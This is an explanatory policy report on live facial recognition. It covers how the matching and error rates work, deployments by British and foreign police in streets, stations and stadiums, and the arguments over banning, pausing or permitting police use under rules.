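# Live Facial Recognition in Streets, Stations and Stadiums: Bans, Moratoria and Permitted Uses

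## How live facial recognition works and what the policy options are

Live facial recognition (LFR) automatically compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the operator wants to find or keep out. It works fast enough for someone to act on a match while the person is still there. Police in Britain run LFR cameras from vans and lampposts, mostly to look for wanted people. Shops use facial recognition to spot suspected thieves, nightclubs use it to spot barred customers, and some stadium owners use it to spot banned fans. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using LFR, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

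Live facial recognition software scans the faces of people who walk past a camera, usually without their consent, and almost none of them are on a watchlist. Some people would permit this under rules, some would ban it, and others would suspend it until the law is ready. Much of the disagreement is about technical details, such as what happens to scans that do not match and how similar two faces must be before an officer approaches someone.

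### One passer-by, step by step

The British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, is piloting live facial recognition at stations in one division under its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026). An officer of at least superintendent rank must authorise each deployment in writing, though an inspector can do so in an emergency. Staff compile a watchlist within the 24 hours before the deployment, normally from custody photographs. It covers suspects in serious cases, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain bail conditions or court orders.

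Software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that represents the features of the face. Templates made by one product do not work in another. A police force that changes its algorithm has to recompute them from the original photographs, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the professional guidance for police in England and Wales.

The commuter passes a sign and a bright yellow camera mast. She can take another route, since the police have no power to make her show her face to the camera. If she walks on, she enters the "zone of recognition", where the camera can get a sharp enough and large enough picture of a face. An ordinary two-megapixel camera can cover three or four people side by side, and the software typically needs 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes. The camera may never get a usable image of a short person in a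 dense crowd.

Within seconds, the software detects a face in the video frame, extracts a template from it and compares that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two faces are. If the highest score is above a threshold set in advance, the system raises an alert. The scale depends on the product. Some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Essex Police set theirs at 55.

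For nearly everyone the process stops there, and the system deletes the template. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, deletes it in microseconds, according to *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), a note from 5 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers one of whom acted for the force. The railway police do keep the ordinary video from the mast, which may show the commuter, for up to 31 days. Their policy does not class this video as biometric data.

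If her score instead clears the threshold, an officer or operator compares her face from the video with the watchlist photograph and judges whether glare, crowding, a hat or a weakness in the software could explain the score. The officer can dismiss the alert, but if the match looks plausible, the policy generally expects the officer to approach her and ask questions. An alert alone cannot justify an arrest, a search or detention, so the officer needs to make further checks. The policy lets officers use their powers before those checks if someone refuses to cooperate and the officers genuinely believe they cannot wait. Refusing to give a name is not in itself a crime.

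If she is not the person in the photograph, the police record a confirmed false alert. The railway police then delete her biometric data within 24 hours of the deployment, unless they need it for an investigation or a complaint. The College of Policing's national guidance, *Live facial recognition*, allows forces up to 31 days to delete a false alert.

### Live search, retrospective search and verification

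Retrospective facial recognition searches stored images to identify someone after an event. A detective takes a still from a security camera or a phone and searches it against photographs of people the police have previously arrested. British police make more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, as the Home Office (2025) reports in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. The result is usually a ranked list of similar faces. Mansfield (2023) tested this kind of search for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The set-up tested had no similarity threshold, so it would return candidates even if the person was not in the database, and a human had to be willing to reject them all.

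Face verification compares one person's face with one registered photograph. For example, a season-ticket holder who has registered a photograph looks into a camera at the turnstile, and the software checks whether they are the ticket holder. The fan knows the check is happening, and the software makes only one comparison, while a live system makes thousands.

Police also have a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone in the street and search for a match on the spot. This is nearly as fast as LFR, but the College of Policing treats it as "fundamentally different" because an officer chooses which face to submit.

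That element of choice largely explains why the law separates these uses. A retrospective search starts from an incident and a chosen image, while a live system processes everyone who passes through a place. The EU's AI Act defines "remote biometric identification" as identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparison with a database. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, EU legislators excluded verification from that category because it probably has only a minor impact on fundamental rights, whereas remote systems may process large numbers of people who have done nothing to take part.

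The legal distinction does not quite match the technical one, though. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a stadium gate that checks each arriving visitor against a blacklist. This is technically a watchlist search, the same operation as in the station, but the Commission does not count it as remote because visitors deliberately step up to the camera to get in. Cameras in the stadium's walls or ceiling, whose footage is searched after an incident to identify offenders, do count as remote.

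In a Home Office survey of 3,920 people, 1% said retrospective searches were never acceptable, compared with 8% for live searches for crime and 11% for the phone app. The app looks at one person at a time, so public opinion does not simply track the number of faces scanned.

### Two error rates and one threshold

A live system can fail by missing someone on the list or by flagging someone who is not. Each failure has its own measure, and both are fractions:

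- True-positive identification rate (TPIR) = watchlist members whom the system correctly flags ÷ all watchlist members who pass the camera.
- False-positive identification rate (FPIR) = people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert ÷ all people not on the watchlist who pass the camera.

British police documents often call these the true recognition rate and the false alert rate.

In an invented example of how changing the threshold affects results, ten people on the watchlist and 10,000 people who are not on it walk through a station in a day. The faces and their scores stay the same, and only the threshold changes.

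| Threshold | Watchlist members flagged | TPIR | Others flagged | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.60 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 4 of 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 1 of 10,000 | 0.01% |

For a given crowd, raising the match threshold can remove alerts but never add any. It can therefore lower both the rate at which the system correctly flags people on the watchlist and the rate at which it wrongly flags others, but it can't raise either. No setting minimises both missed suspects and false alerts. A police force has to decide how many missed suspects it will accept to spare one innocent person a conversation with an officer, which is not really a technical question.

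The table also shows why FPIR is easy to misread. At a threshold of 0.50, only one innocent passer-by in 500 triggers an alert, yet 20 of the day's 29 alerts are false because innocent passers-by far outnumber wanted ones. If no wanted person had come through that day, every alert would have been false, with the same FPIR. The College of Policing expects an FPIR of 0.1% or less in most scenarios, and the lowest setting in the table would exceed that.

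In Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a paper on how the force set its threshold, the police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, considers lowering it from 55 to 51. He says this would increase identifications by 1.7% and the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%, and doubts that it would be worth it. The false alarm figure seems to come from a laboratory test with a watchlist of 180,000 images. With a watchlist a tenth as long, the increase would be roughly a tenth as large, so the case against 51 is weaker than it looks.

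The police can compute TPIR only if they know who walked past, and on an ordinary day nobody knows how many wanted people the system missed. Forces therefore put officers or staff on a special test list, send them through the crowd and count the alerts. The railway police's policy defines two versions of FPIR. One counts every false alert the software raises, and the other counts only those left after the operator has dismissed the obvious mistakes. The second will normally be lower, and it depends on the staff as well as the software.

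### Why a longer watchlist means more false alerts

Most search algorithms compare the passer-by with every image on the list. For someone who isn't on the list, a false positive occurs if any of those comparisons reaches the threshold, according to *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications* by NIST, the US standards agency. Each image added to the list therefore creates another chance of a false positive.

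If a single comparison has probability p of producing a false match, and the list holds N images, the chance of a false alert on one innocent passer-by is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about N × p when the result is small. If p is one in ten million, a list of 1,000 images triggers a false alert for about one innocent passer-by in 10,000, and a list of 10,000 images for about one in 1,000. In a crowd of 20,000, that means about two false alerts with the shorter list and twenty with the longer one.

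The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) relies on the false positive identification rate (FPIR) being proportional to the length of the watchlist. The laboratory ran its test with a list of 180,000 images, then divided the resulting FPIR by ten and by a hundred to estimate the rates for lists a tenth and a hundredth as long. It treated the true positive identification rate (TPIR) as unaffected by length, which makes sense because the wanted person's photograph is still on the shorter list and gets the same score.

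The formula simplifies by treating the comparisons as independent and equally likely to produce a match. In reality, a passer-by is more likely to match a list full of people who resemble her, and NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms do not search through independent comparisons. The College of Policing also advises that the size of the crowd greatly affects the number of false alerts and the size of the list affects it less, whereas in the formula doubling either one doubles the expected number.

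### Permit, ban or pause

Permission under rules lets operators use LFR if they meet set conditions. Britain already takes this approach, though POST found no statute specifically on facial recognition. The police rely instead on common law, general legislation and their own guidance. In November 2026 the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

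A ban prohibits the technology indefinitely, but it may cover only some uses. In 2023 the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called for a ban on "untargeted" real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*.

A moratorium prohibits use until a set date or until stated conditions are met. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties, asks for a halt to the British rollout until a data-protection condition is met.

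The labels "ban", "moratorium" and "permission" can mislead. A ban with broad exceptions for serious crime may allow more scanning than a permission with strict conditions, and a moratorium whose conditions nobody can meet is a ban in practice. But the type of moratorium does matter if legislators do nothing, because one with an end date lapses and scanning resumes, while a conditional one stays in force.

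It therefore helps to check what a given law covers, whatever its label, starting with whom it binds. The Home Office consulted on a framework for law enforcement only, which would leave shops and nightclubs under general data-protection law. Page (2026) argues in *Two cameras, two rules* that new law should cover retailers as well as police, because both run live systems in public places. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government now plans a separate code for businesses.

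Laws also differ on whether they restrict live searches, retrospective searches or both. A law that restricts only live use has to define how much delay makes a search retrospective. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the law by waiting a few minutes. The preamble to the AI Act rules out using minor delays to get around its restrictions on live use.

Another policy choice is which offences justify a search. The railway police will look for suspects in their two most serious categories of crime, but in the third only if the case involves domestic violence or violence against women and girls. Public support also varies by offence. In the Home Office survey, 88% of respondents accepted live searches for terrorist activity and 56% for antisocial behaviour.

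A police superintendent now authorises deployments. That power could stay within the police or move to an outside body. The Home Office asked whether some uses should need permission from an independent overseer.

Sanctions vary most. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner cannot inspect surveillance cameras or enforce rules about them, whereas the Information Commissioner can issue enforcement notices and fines for data-protection breaches. The Home Office consulted on letting the new watchdog issue compliance notices and seek court injunctions against uses that pose significant risks.

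## Where police use it: streets, stations and major events

British police mostly run LFR from vans that carry the cameras and computers. A van parks on a busy street for a few hours while officers stand nearby to respond to alerts. In London, these deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*.

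### Vans on British streets

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than one million faces in 34 deployments in Westminster in 2025, according to Campbell-Lange in *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of 'facial recognition'*. That averages about 30,000 faces per deployment. The total probably counts some people more than once, because the system keeps no template that would let it recognise someone who returns later. Deployment sites in the borough include Oxford Circus, Leicester Square and Paddington station, so visitors to the West End, London's main shopping and theatre district, were walking past LFR cameras well before the Met announced fixed ones there.

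Vans are also spreading outside London. Thames Valley Police acquired two and first used them on 22 December 2025 on Cornmarket Street in Oxford, according to Thames Valley PCC's *Thames Valley Police launches Live Facial Recognition technology*. The Home Office has put £11 million into tripling the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales. In August 2026 eight civil-liberties groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its rollout, according to Collings's *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (2026). POST's count of 13 forces, from March 2026, is probably already too low.

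Some English councils have also deployed real-time matching using a police database, according to *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* (Peters, 2026). It is unclear whether the government's planned code for police or its code for businesses would apply to councils.

### From vans to lampposts

In October 2025 the Met made its first use of fixed cameras for LFR, attaching them to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street, in south London. Over six months officers ran 24 operations there, and more than 470,000 people walked past, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

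The force reported 173 arrests, or one every 35 minutes, which implies about 100 hours of scanning. The average operation therefore lasted a little over four hours, and roughly 4,700 people passed the cameras each hour. The cameras were off for about 98% of the six months.

So far, police have used the fixed cameras for similar hours to van-mounted ones. The fixed cameras haven't scanned more people per deployment either, with about 20,000 in Croydon compared with an average of 30,000 in Westminster. The choice of street seems to affect the number of people scanned more than how the camera is mounted.

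During the pilot, staff watched the camera feeds remotely, which freed the vans for use elsewhere and let the Met cover more places at once. Specialist LFR officers and neighbourhood teams still attended every operation in person to stop people and answer questions.

The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* also reports that the average time to locate a wanted person fell by more than half compared with vans. Some of that gain may come from the location. The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot where earlier deployments had gone well, and there may have been fewer wanted people to find where the vans were used.

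Unlike a van, a lamppost camera could run all day. At the Croydon rate, scanning for ten hours a day would match the whole pilot's total in ten days. The Met switches the cameras on only when officers are present, so the number of available officers limits the hours. But no statute specific to facial recognition sets that limit, and a force could extend the hours by finding more officers or changing this practice.

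The Met's plans grew quickly in 2026. In January, halfway through the Croydon pilot, the force had no plans to extend it to other areas. By the end of the pilot, it had decided to keep using the cameras in Croydon as part of its regular deployments. In June it announced fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and a faster rollout across London from 2027 (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). According to a newspaper report summarised by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the force intends to put them in six more areas of London within about a year (*The Guardian – Fixed facial recognition cameras to be installed in West End*, 2026).

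### Oxford Street

Oxford Street is the first big test of fixed cameras in central London. As of late October 2026 they were not yet live, and the Met planned to introduce them in December, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest. About 500,000 people walk along the street each day, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *СМИ* (2026), drawing on the British agency PA. That is more people in one day than passed the Croydon cameras in six months. The cameras would scan only people who pass while they are on, but even a few hours of use could mean scanning a very large number of people.

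According to the same report, the Met will then extend the cameras to other streets in the West End and Soho. Under the June announcement, cameras were due to cover the whole area by December, so the wider rollout may be running late. According to *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026), the June plan involved dozens of cameras scanning hundreds of thousands of faces a day.

Accounts differ on whether these cameras are permanent. The Met says its fixed cameras will not stay in one place permanently, because officers can move them as crime patterns change. According to Big Brother Watch, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants permanent cameras on Oxford Street as part of a plan to pedestrianise it. If cameras are built into a redesigned street, police may never have to justify their location again, as they would from time to time with cameras that are moved in response to crime figures.

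Businesses may pay for some of this. New West End Company, which represents businesses in the district, told the Met that it was exploring funding opportunities with the force and other partners. This would raise the question of whether shops that help pay for police cameras get a say in where the cameras go or how much of the watchlist consists of shoplifters.

### Railway stations and airports

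The British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026, according to dig.watch's *British Transport Police trial live facial recognition at London Bridge station*. The trial was originally planned to last six months, and the force's partners in planning it included the Department for Transport and Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's rail infrastructure. King's Cross and Liverpool Street followed. According to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026), the force moved into the London Underground on 11 August, starting at Victoria, and extended the trial to November, rotating the equipment between Underground and mainline stations.

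Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, presents the trial mainly as a way to reduce sexual violence and harassment on its network. It says the watchlist covers serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. In the same announcement, the police officer responsible for the trial says the list also includes people who may be breaching bail conditions or court orders, which is closer to the force's written policy. Passengers who support the cameras as a way to find sex offenders may not realise that police also use them to find people who have broken a bail condition.

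Cameras are harder to avoid at stations than on streets, because a commuter may have only one convenient station, while a shopper may be able to cross the road.

Police in the German state of Hesse began using LFR in the district around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. They need a judge's order and search mainly for missing people, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and people thought to pose a terrorist threat. London's criteria are much broader. The Met says it has used LFR to catch prolific shoplifters, who would not qualify as targets in Frankfurt.

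Moscow has run facial recognition continuously across its metro since 2020. The authorities say it is for finding wanted people, but police have also used facial recognition to trace a peaceful protester who was later arrested in the metro.

Most of the facial recognition that travellers encounter at airports is verification, in which an electronic gate compares the traveller's face with their passport photograph. Police have also tried watchlist searches. Belgium's federal police tested LFR at Brussels Airport, and in 2019 the country's police oversight body found that the test lacked a proper legal basis and told the force to stop.

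### Carnival, football and the World Cup

The Met first tried LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in west London, in 2016. The Home Office says police used it at the 2026 carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Registered offenders are not necessarily wanted for anything, and most of those stopped were apparently free to attend. In these cases, police used LFR to check whether known offenders were obeying their restrictions.

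If the system correctly recognises a registered offender, the alert counts as true even if the stop finds that they are breaking no rule. A force could therefore have almost no false alerts and still stop many people who had done nothing wrong that day.

Some of the earliest British police deployments of LFR were for football matches. South Wales Police used it around the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, and again in January 2020 at a match between Cardiff City and Swansea City to look for people banned from attending games. Police cameras outside a ground and a club's own cameras at the turnstiles may look for the same banned fan, but the police and the club control their own watchlists and have different powers to act on a facial match.

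The 2026 World Cup, held in the United States, Canada and Mexico, brought a large increase in surveillance, but much less of it was clearly police LFR than the publicity might suggest. Techdirt's *World Cup Propels Surveillance To New Heights* (2026), an article by the privacy lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna, reports that stadiums in the host cities had facial recognition cameras able to analyse the faces of people in and around the venues. The presence of these cameras doesn't show that police were comparing the crowd with a watchlist, or who would have received an alert.

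Other World Cup security systems were clearly not facial recognition. Seattle's mayor turned on and expanded a network of street cameras that the city had shut down over concerns about biometric privacy. This was a video surveillance system, which can record or analyse footage without identifying anyone by face. Dallas and New Jersey had robot dogs carrying cameras, and several states bought drones. The US government spent more than $1 billion on World Cup security, but that total also covered bomb squads, transit protection and other measures, so it is a poor guide to spending on facial recognition.

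Some American stadiums use facial recognition for ticketing, letting fans enter by showing their face. This is verification, and it becomes a police search only if someone also compares the fan with a list of wanted people. The same camera can do both, so a photograph of a "facial recognition gate" isn't enough to tell which one it was doing.

### City-wide networks elsewhere

São Paulo's city government runs one of the largest systems outside Europe and North America. Its Smart Sampa programme had more than 20,000 cameras by early 2025, including private cameras connected to the network. It looks for fugitives and missing people, among other things, and sends municipal guards or police when it finds a match. Smart Sampa can look for the same person across much of the city at once, while Hesse's police watch one district and the Met watches a street for an afternoon.

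Buenos Aires operated a city-wide system to find fugitives until a court suspended it in 2022. In New Orleans, a private non-profit's camera network sent alerts to police despite the city's restrictions. In neither city did the police alone buy the cameras, run them and answer for their use.

In India, Delhi Police have installed cameras that check faces against a watchlist at the entrances to the Republic Day parade. This deployment resembles the carnival one more than São Paulo's network because it covers a single event with controlled entrances.

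Chinese police were using facial recognition to find wanted people at large events by 2018. In April that year, officers in Nanchang arrested a man at a pop concert attended by about 60,000 people after cameras at the entrance identified him. China's personal information law allows image collection and identification equipment in public places where public security requires it, with signs to inform people. London also has signs where police use facial recognition. The bigger differences between China and London are in how many places have the cameras, how long they run and who can challenge their use.

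| Place | Operator | Main purpose | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, including Croydon and the planned Oxford Street cameras | Metropolitan Police | Find wanted people and check compliance with court orders | Common law, general legislation and force policy. The High Court upheld the policy in April 2026, and an appeal is planned |
| London railway and Underground stations | British Transport Police | Find suspects, people wanted by the courts and people breaching bail or court orders | General law and force policy |
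| Frankfurt station district | Hesse state police | Find missing people, victims of certain crimes and terrorist threats | State police law, with a judge's order |
| Moscow metro | City authorities and police | Officially, find wanted people | Russian law and city rules. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of rights in a 2023 case |
| São Paulo | City government, with police | Find fugitives and missing people | Municipal programme. Brazil's general data-protection law largely exempts public security |
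| Chinese cities | Police | Find wanted people, among other public-security uses | Personal information law, which allows identification in public places for public security |

The planned appeal against the London ruling comes from Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*.

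## The case for permitting police use under rules

Supporters of letting police use LFR under rules share the argument that it finds dangerous people with little harm to everyone else, and that rules can keep that harm small. The most prominent advocates in Britain are the Home Office and Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner.

A majority of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, agrees with them. On 2 July 2026 members voted 14 to 3 for a motion backing the Met's continued use of LFR "when deployed lawfully and transparently" (*Mayor should gauge London Boroughs' support for Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). In the motion, proposed by Emma Best, they accepted that many Londoners have legitimate concerns. They asked the mayor and the commissioner to write to every borough council to reassure it about the technology and ask whether it supports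 deployments in its area, but did not propose giving councils a veto.

The motion calls the existing safeguards "robust and tightly controlled". Four months later the Home Office described the legal requirements as "a vast patchwork system" that needed clear, consistent laws. So supporters of LFR disagree about whether Britain already has the rules that would justify it.

### Finding people who would otherwise stay at large

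Police often have a suspect's name and photograph but don't know where the suspect is. Officers can visit the last known address, but a suspect who has moved may stay free until police stop them for something else. No officer can memorise thousands of faces, but LFR lets a small team look for everyone on a list at once in a busy place. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the Home Office that the technology finds offenders "missing for years" and leads to more arrests than would otherwise be possible.

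In an interview with Wexler (2026), *London Metropolitan Police Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley on crime reduction strategies*, Rowley said a two-hour operation in a busy, high-crime area might produce 15 arrests, including those of people wanted for assault and rape. That figure is probably much higher than usual, since the Croydon pilot averaged three or four arrests in two hours.

LFR also helps police check on people who are not hiding, such as registered sex offenders. Police know where these offenders are supposed to live but can't follow them around. In June 2026, Rowley said in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology* that one in three of those stopped after an LFR alert were breaching their conditions, and that police had previously been missing these breaches. At the Notting Hill Carnival that summer, police arrested only about one in twelve of the offenders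 they stopped, though some breaches may not lead to an arrest.

This argument assumes that the people arrested would otherwise have stayed free, which is plausible for someone who has been missing for years. Police might soon have found others by visiting their homes, and arrest totals do not separate the two groups. Forces could test the assumption by publishing how long each person had been wanted and what officers had already tried.

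Some of the best-known success stories involve other forms of facial recognition, not LFR. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* describes how officers identified a missing 15-year-old with a phone app, and an attacker by matching security footage to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier. Rowley thinks facial recognition may prove more significant than DNA, partly because retrospective searches of shop footage immediately produce a suspect's name 40% of the time. Police could keep using all of these tools under a ban that covered only live use.

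### The comparison with stop and search

Rowley's most distinctive argument is that LFR is less intrusive than ordinary policing of crime hotspots. Officers who stop and search people on suspicion of carrying items such as weapons or drugs will search some innocent people in public, however good their instincts are. With LFR, almost everyone walks on without delay, and the software deletes their facial template.

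Rowley told Wexler that about three million people walked past the Met's cameras in 2025 and that the system misidentified eight of them. Officers stopped four of the eight and spoke to each for a minute or two. The Assembly's motion puts the number of false alerts that year at 12. In his June speech, Rowley said that an LFR alert is nearly three times as likely as a stop and search to lead to an arrest, and called LFR "more fair".

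A similar argument compares LFR with an officer who stands outside a station holding a photograph of a wanted man. The officer looks at everyone who comes out and may remember some of them, while the software deletes the templates of people who do not match. Gikay (2026), who teaches law and AI at Brunel University of London, points to this deletion as a built-in safeguard in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, and adds that the Home Office's immigration deployments keep no video footage either. But an officer can look for only a few faces at a time, and LFR removes this limit on how much searching police can do.

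The comparison of arrest rates is less impressive than it sounds. Many people are on an LFR watchlist because police already have grounds to arrest them, so a correct alert will often end in an arrest. A stop and search starts from a suspicion that may be wrong, and it can turn up something that does not warrant an arrest. The comparison also leaves out everyone who was scanned without an alert. The Met made 1,135 arrests using LFR in 2025 and scanned roughly 2,600 faces for each one. If a scan followed by deletion does not intrude on anyone, their omission doesn't matter and Rowley is clearly right. If each scan intrudes a little, the total intrusion could be large, and people will disagree about how to weigh it against a smaller number of searches.

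Live facial recognition also has to reduce the number of searches police carry out if it is to spare people from being searched, and Rowley gives no figure for searches avoided. The two tactics overlap only partly, because facial recognition flags only people on the watchlist and can't lead police to a knife carried by anyone else.

LFR stops officers from picking people out of a crowd on a hunch. Rowley also relies on National Physical Laboratory tests, which he says show that the software is equally accurate for men and women, and for Black and white people, at the settings the Met uses. But even perfectly accurate software would reproduce any unfairness in the watchlist. If police have arrested one group too readily in the past, that group will be over-represented in the custody photographs.

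### An officer makes the decision

Supporters argue that because an officer checks each alert, a software error should lead to no more than a short conversation with an innocent person. In comments published by the Home Office, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said one of his conditions for supporting LFR was "a real police officer making the final decision". The minister Sarah Jones gave a similar assurance to a UK parliamentary committee when it raised concerns about bias, according to a committee letter.

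Rowley's figures offer a small test of human review. Officers dismissed four of the eight misidentifications on sight. They stopped the other four people and let them go after talking to them.

Evidence from retrospective searches is less reassuring. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the match and acted inappropriately. The inspectors did not examine LFR. An officer responding to a live alert can question the person straight away, which should help, but has much less time to think than a detective at a desk. Requiring an officer to make the decision does not ensure that the officer checks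 the match properly, so the case for permitting police use depends on training and supervision.

Leaving the decision to an officer also doesn't address the objection to the scan itself, because the software has already scanned everyone who walked past by the time the officer decides anything.

### What a ban would give up

Gikay argues that a ban or moratorium would deprive police of a tool that works and the public of the evidence needed to regulate it well. The Met used LFR to arrest more than 900 wanted people in a single year, he says, which would have been impossible if Britain had adopted earlier proposals to stop its use. There would also have been no experience of using it safely. He adds that this period led to two independent audits of whether the technology works equally well for different groups.

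Gikay is only partly right about the evidence, because a ban on police use need not stop researchers from measuring error rates with volunteers in a laboratory. But it would be hard to learn how officers respond to alerts on a busy street without deploying the system there.

The stronger part of the argument is that many of the feared harms come from particular uses. Gikay thinks it would be hard to justify scanning hundreds of thousands of people just to find someone suspected of displaying an insulting sign. A law could forbid that deployment and still allow searches for a murder suspect or a missing child, which a total ban would prevent.

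Supporters also appeal to history. Gikay notes that campaigners and academics once opposed security cameras, which are now widely accepted. Rowley cites fingerprints and body-worn cameras. He also mentions that Victorian detectives collected death masks of executed criminals, believing that skull shape revealed criminality, but later abandoned the idea. Police have adopted both good and bad technologies, so people's eventual acceptance of some of them is weak evidence that LFR deserves acceptance.

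William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports regulated police use even though he says LFR is intrusive and conflicts directly with rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he backs the government's plan to legislate because clear law and effective safeguards could reduce the risks while letting police use the technology. His case is more cautious than Rowley's, but it depends more on the quality of the rules.

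### What the public thinks

Advocates often cite public support. The main source is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), an online survey in January 2025 of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. The sample was drawn at random from an existing panel, and 40% of those invited took part. Asked about "the use of facial recognition technology in policing" in general, 64% supported it and 11% opposed it.

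Survey respondents then received descriptions of four uses and said how acceptable each was. In the LFR description, a police van scans passers-by, the system flags a possible match to a suspect, and an officer reviews the match and approaches the person.

| Use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
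| LFR to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% | 4% |
| LFR to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% | 4% |
| Phone app to identify someone in the street | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% | 5% |

The Home Office reports that 88% of respondents found LFR acceptable for finding suspects, but this includes the 29% who said "sometimes". Acceptance varied widely by location, from 81% at airports and 70% at train and bus stations to 61% in shopping centres and high streets and 37% on residential streets. In high-crime areas, 79% considered it always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% in low-crime areas.

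Of the 306 people who had said LFR was never acceptable for finding suspects, 54% accepted it for murder when shown a list of offences, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence. This suggests that a complete ban has little public support. It also shows how much the answers depend on whether a question makes people think of murder.

The survey is good evidence that most people accept some police use of LFR, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular deployment. Only a quarter of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition, and the LFR scenario did not mention wrong matches, the length of the watchlist or what happened to everyone else's data. When given a list of possible concerns, 49% of respondents were worried about false identification and 68% about misuse or hacking.

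Support also depends on trust. Among people who trusted the police completely, 81% supported facial recognition in policing, compared with 30% of those who did not trust the police at all. A January 2026 University of Reading survey found that only about 55% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, down from 63% in 2020. Yet almost 80% of the same sample were comfortable with police using it to search for people on watchlists, Policing Insight reports.

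Rowley puts support in London higher, at 80% to 85%, and attributes this partly to the Met's "communications and marketing". If he is right, the polls partly measure how well the police have made their case. Most of the 36 Londoners in the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (June 2026) supported greater use of police technology, but with conditions.

The views of the people most affected can also differ from the national percentages. Black respondents to the Home Office survey were more likely to oppose police use, and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid an area with LFR. The survey included only 207 Black respondents, even though the researchers deliberately recruited more people from ethnic minorities, so the Home Office had good reason to hold a separate public dialogue with under-represented groups, who might not respond to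 an ordinary consultation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) lists both the survey and the dialogue as evidence considered in drafting its proposals. Neither can settle whether a majority may consent to scans on behalf of people who object.

### Broad and narrow permission

Supporters disagree about whom police should look for. The Met takes a broad view and counts finding prolific shoplifters among its successes. The head of the National Police Chiefs' Council also sees facial recognition as a way to reduce petty crime, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition, not more officers, will cut petty crime*. Ministers have sometimes made a narrower case. In August 2025 the Home Office said police would use the technology to find sex offenders and people wanted for the most serious crimes.

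The civil-liberties group Liberty wants a ban, but its *I oppose facial recognition* sets out the minimum limits it wants if police keep using LFR. Police could use it only to find missing people, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and suspects in serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or safety. Someone independent would have to approve its use, and the public would get at least 14 days' warning. Many current watchlists would not meet these limits.

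Gikay's proposal falls between the two. Deployments would have to address serious harm, unless police were searching for vulnerable people. Police could add people wanted for minor offences to a watchlist only if the main purpose was to find serious offenders. An independent body could authorise exceptions. Without an exception, police could not run a deployment aimed only at petty offenders, but a list with a few violent suspects and hundreds of shoplifters might still pass, depending on how police describe its main purpose. Gikay would also let the frequency of an offence count towards its seriousness, so shoplifting could qualify as serious.

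The need to find murderers and missing children does not justify a watchlist made up mostly of people wanted for minor offences. Supporters of broad use need to show either that arrests for minor offences also justify scanning passers-by, or that adding more names does passers-by almost no extra harm. The second claim is doubtful, because a longer list produces more false alerts.

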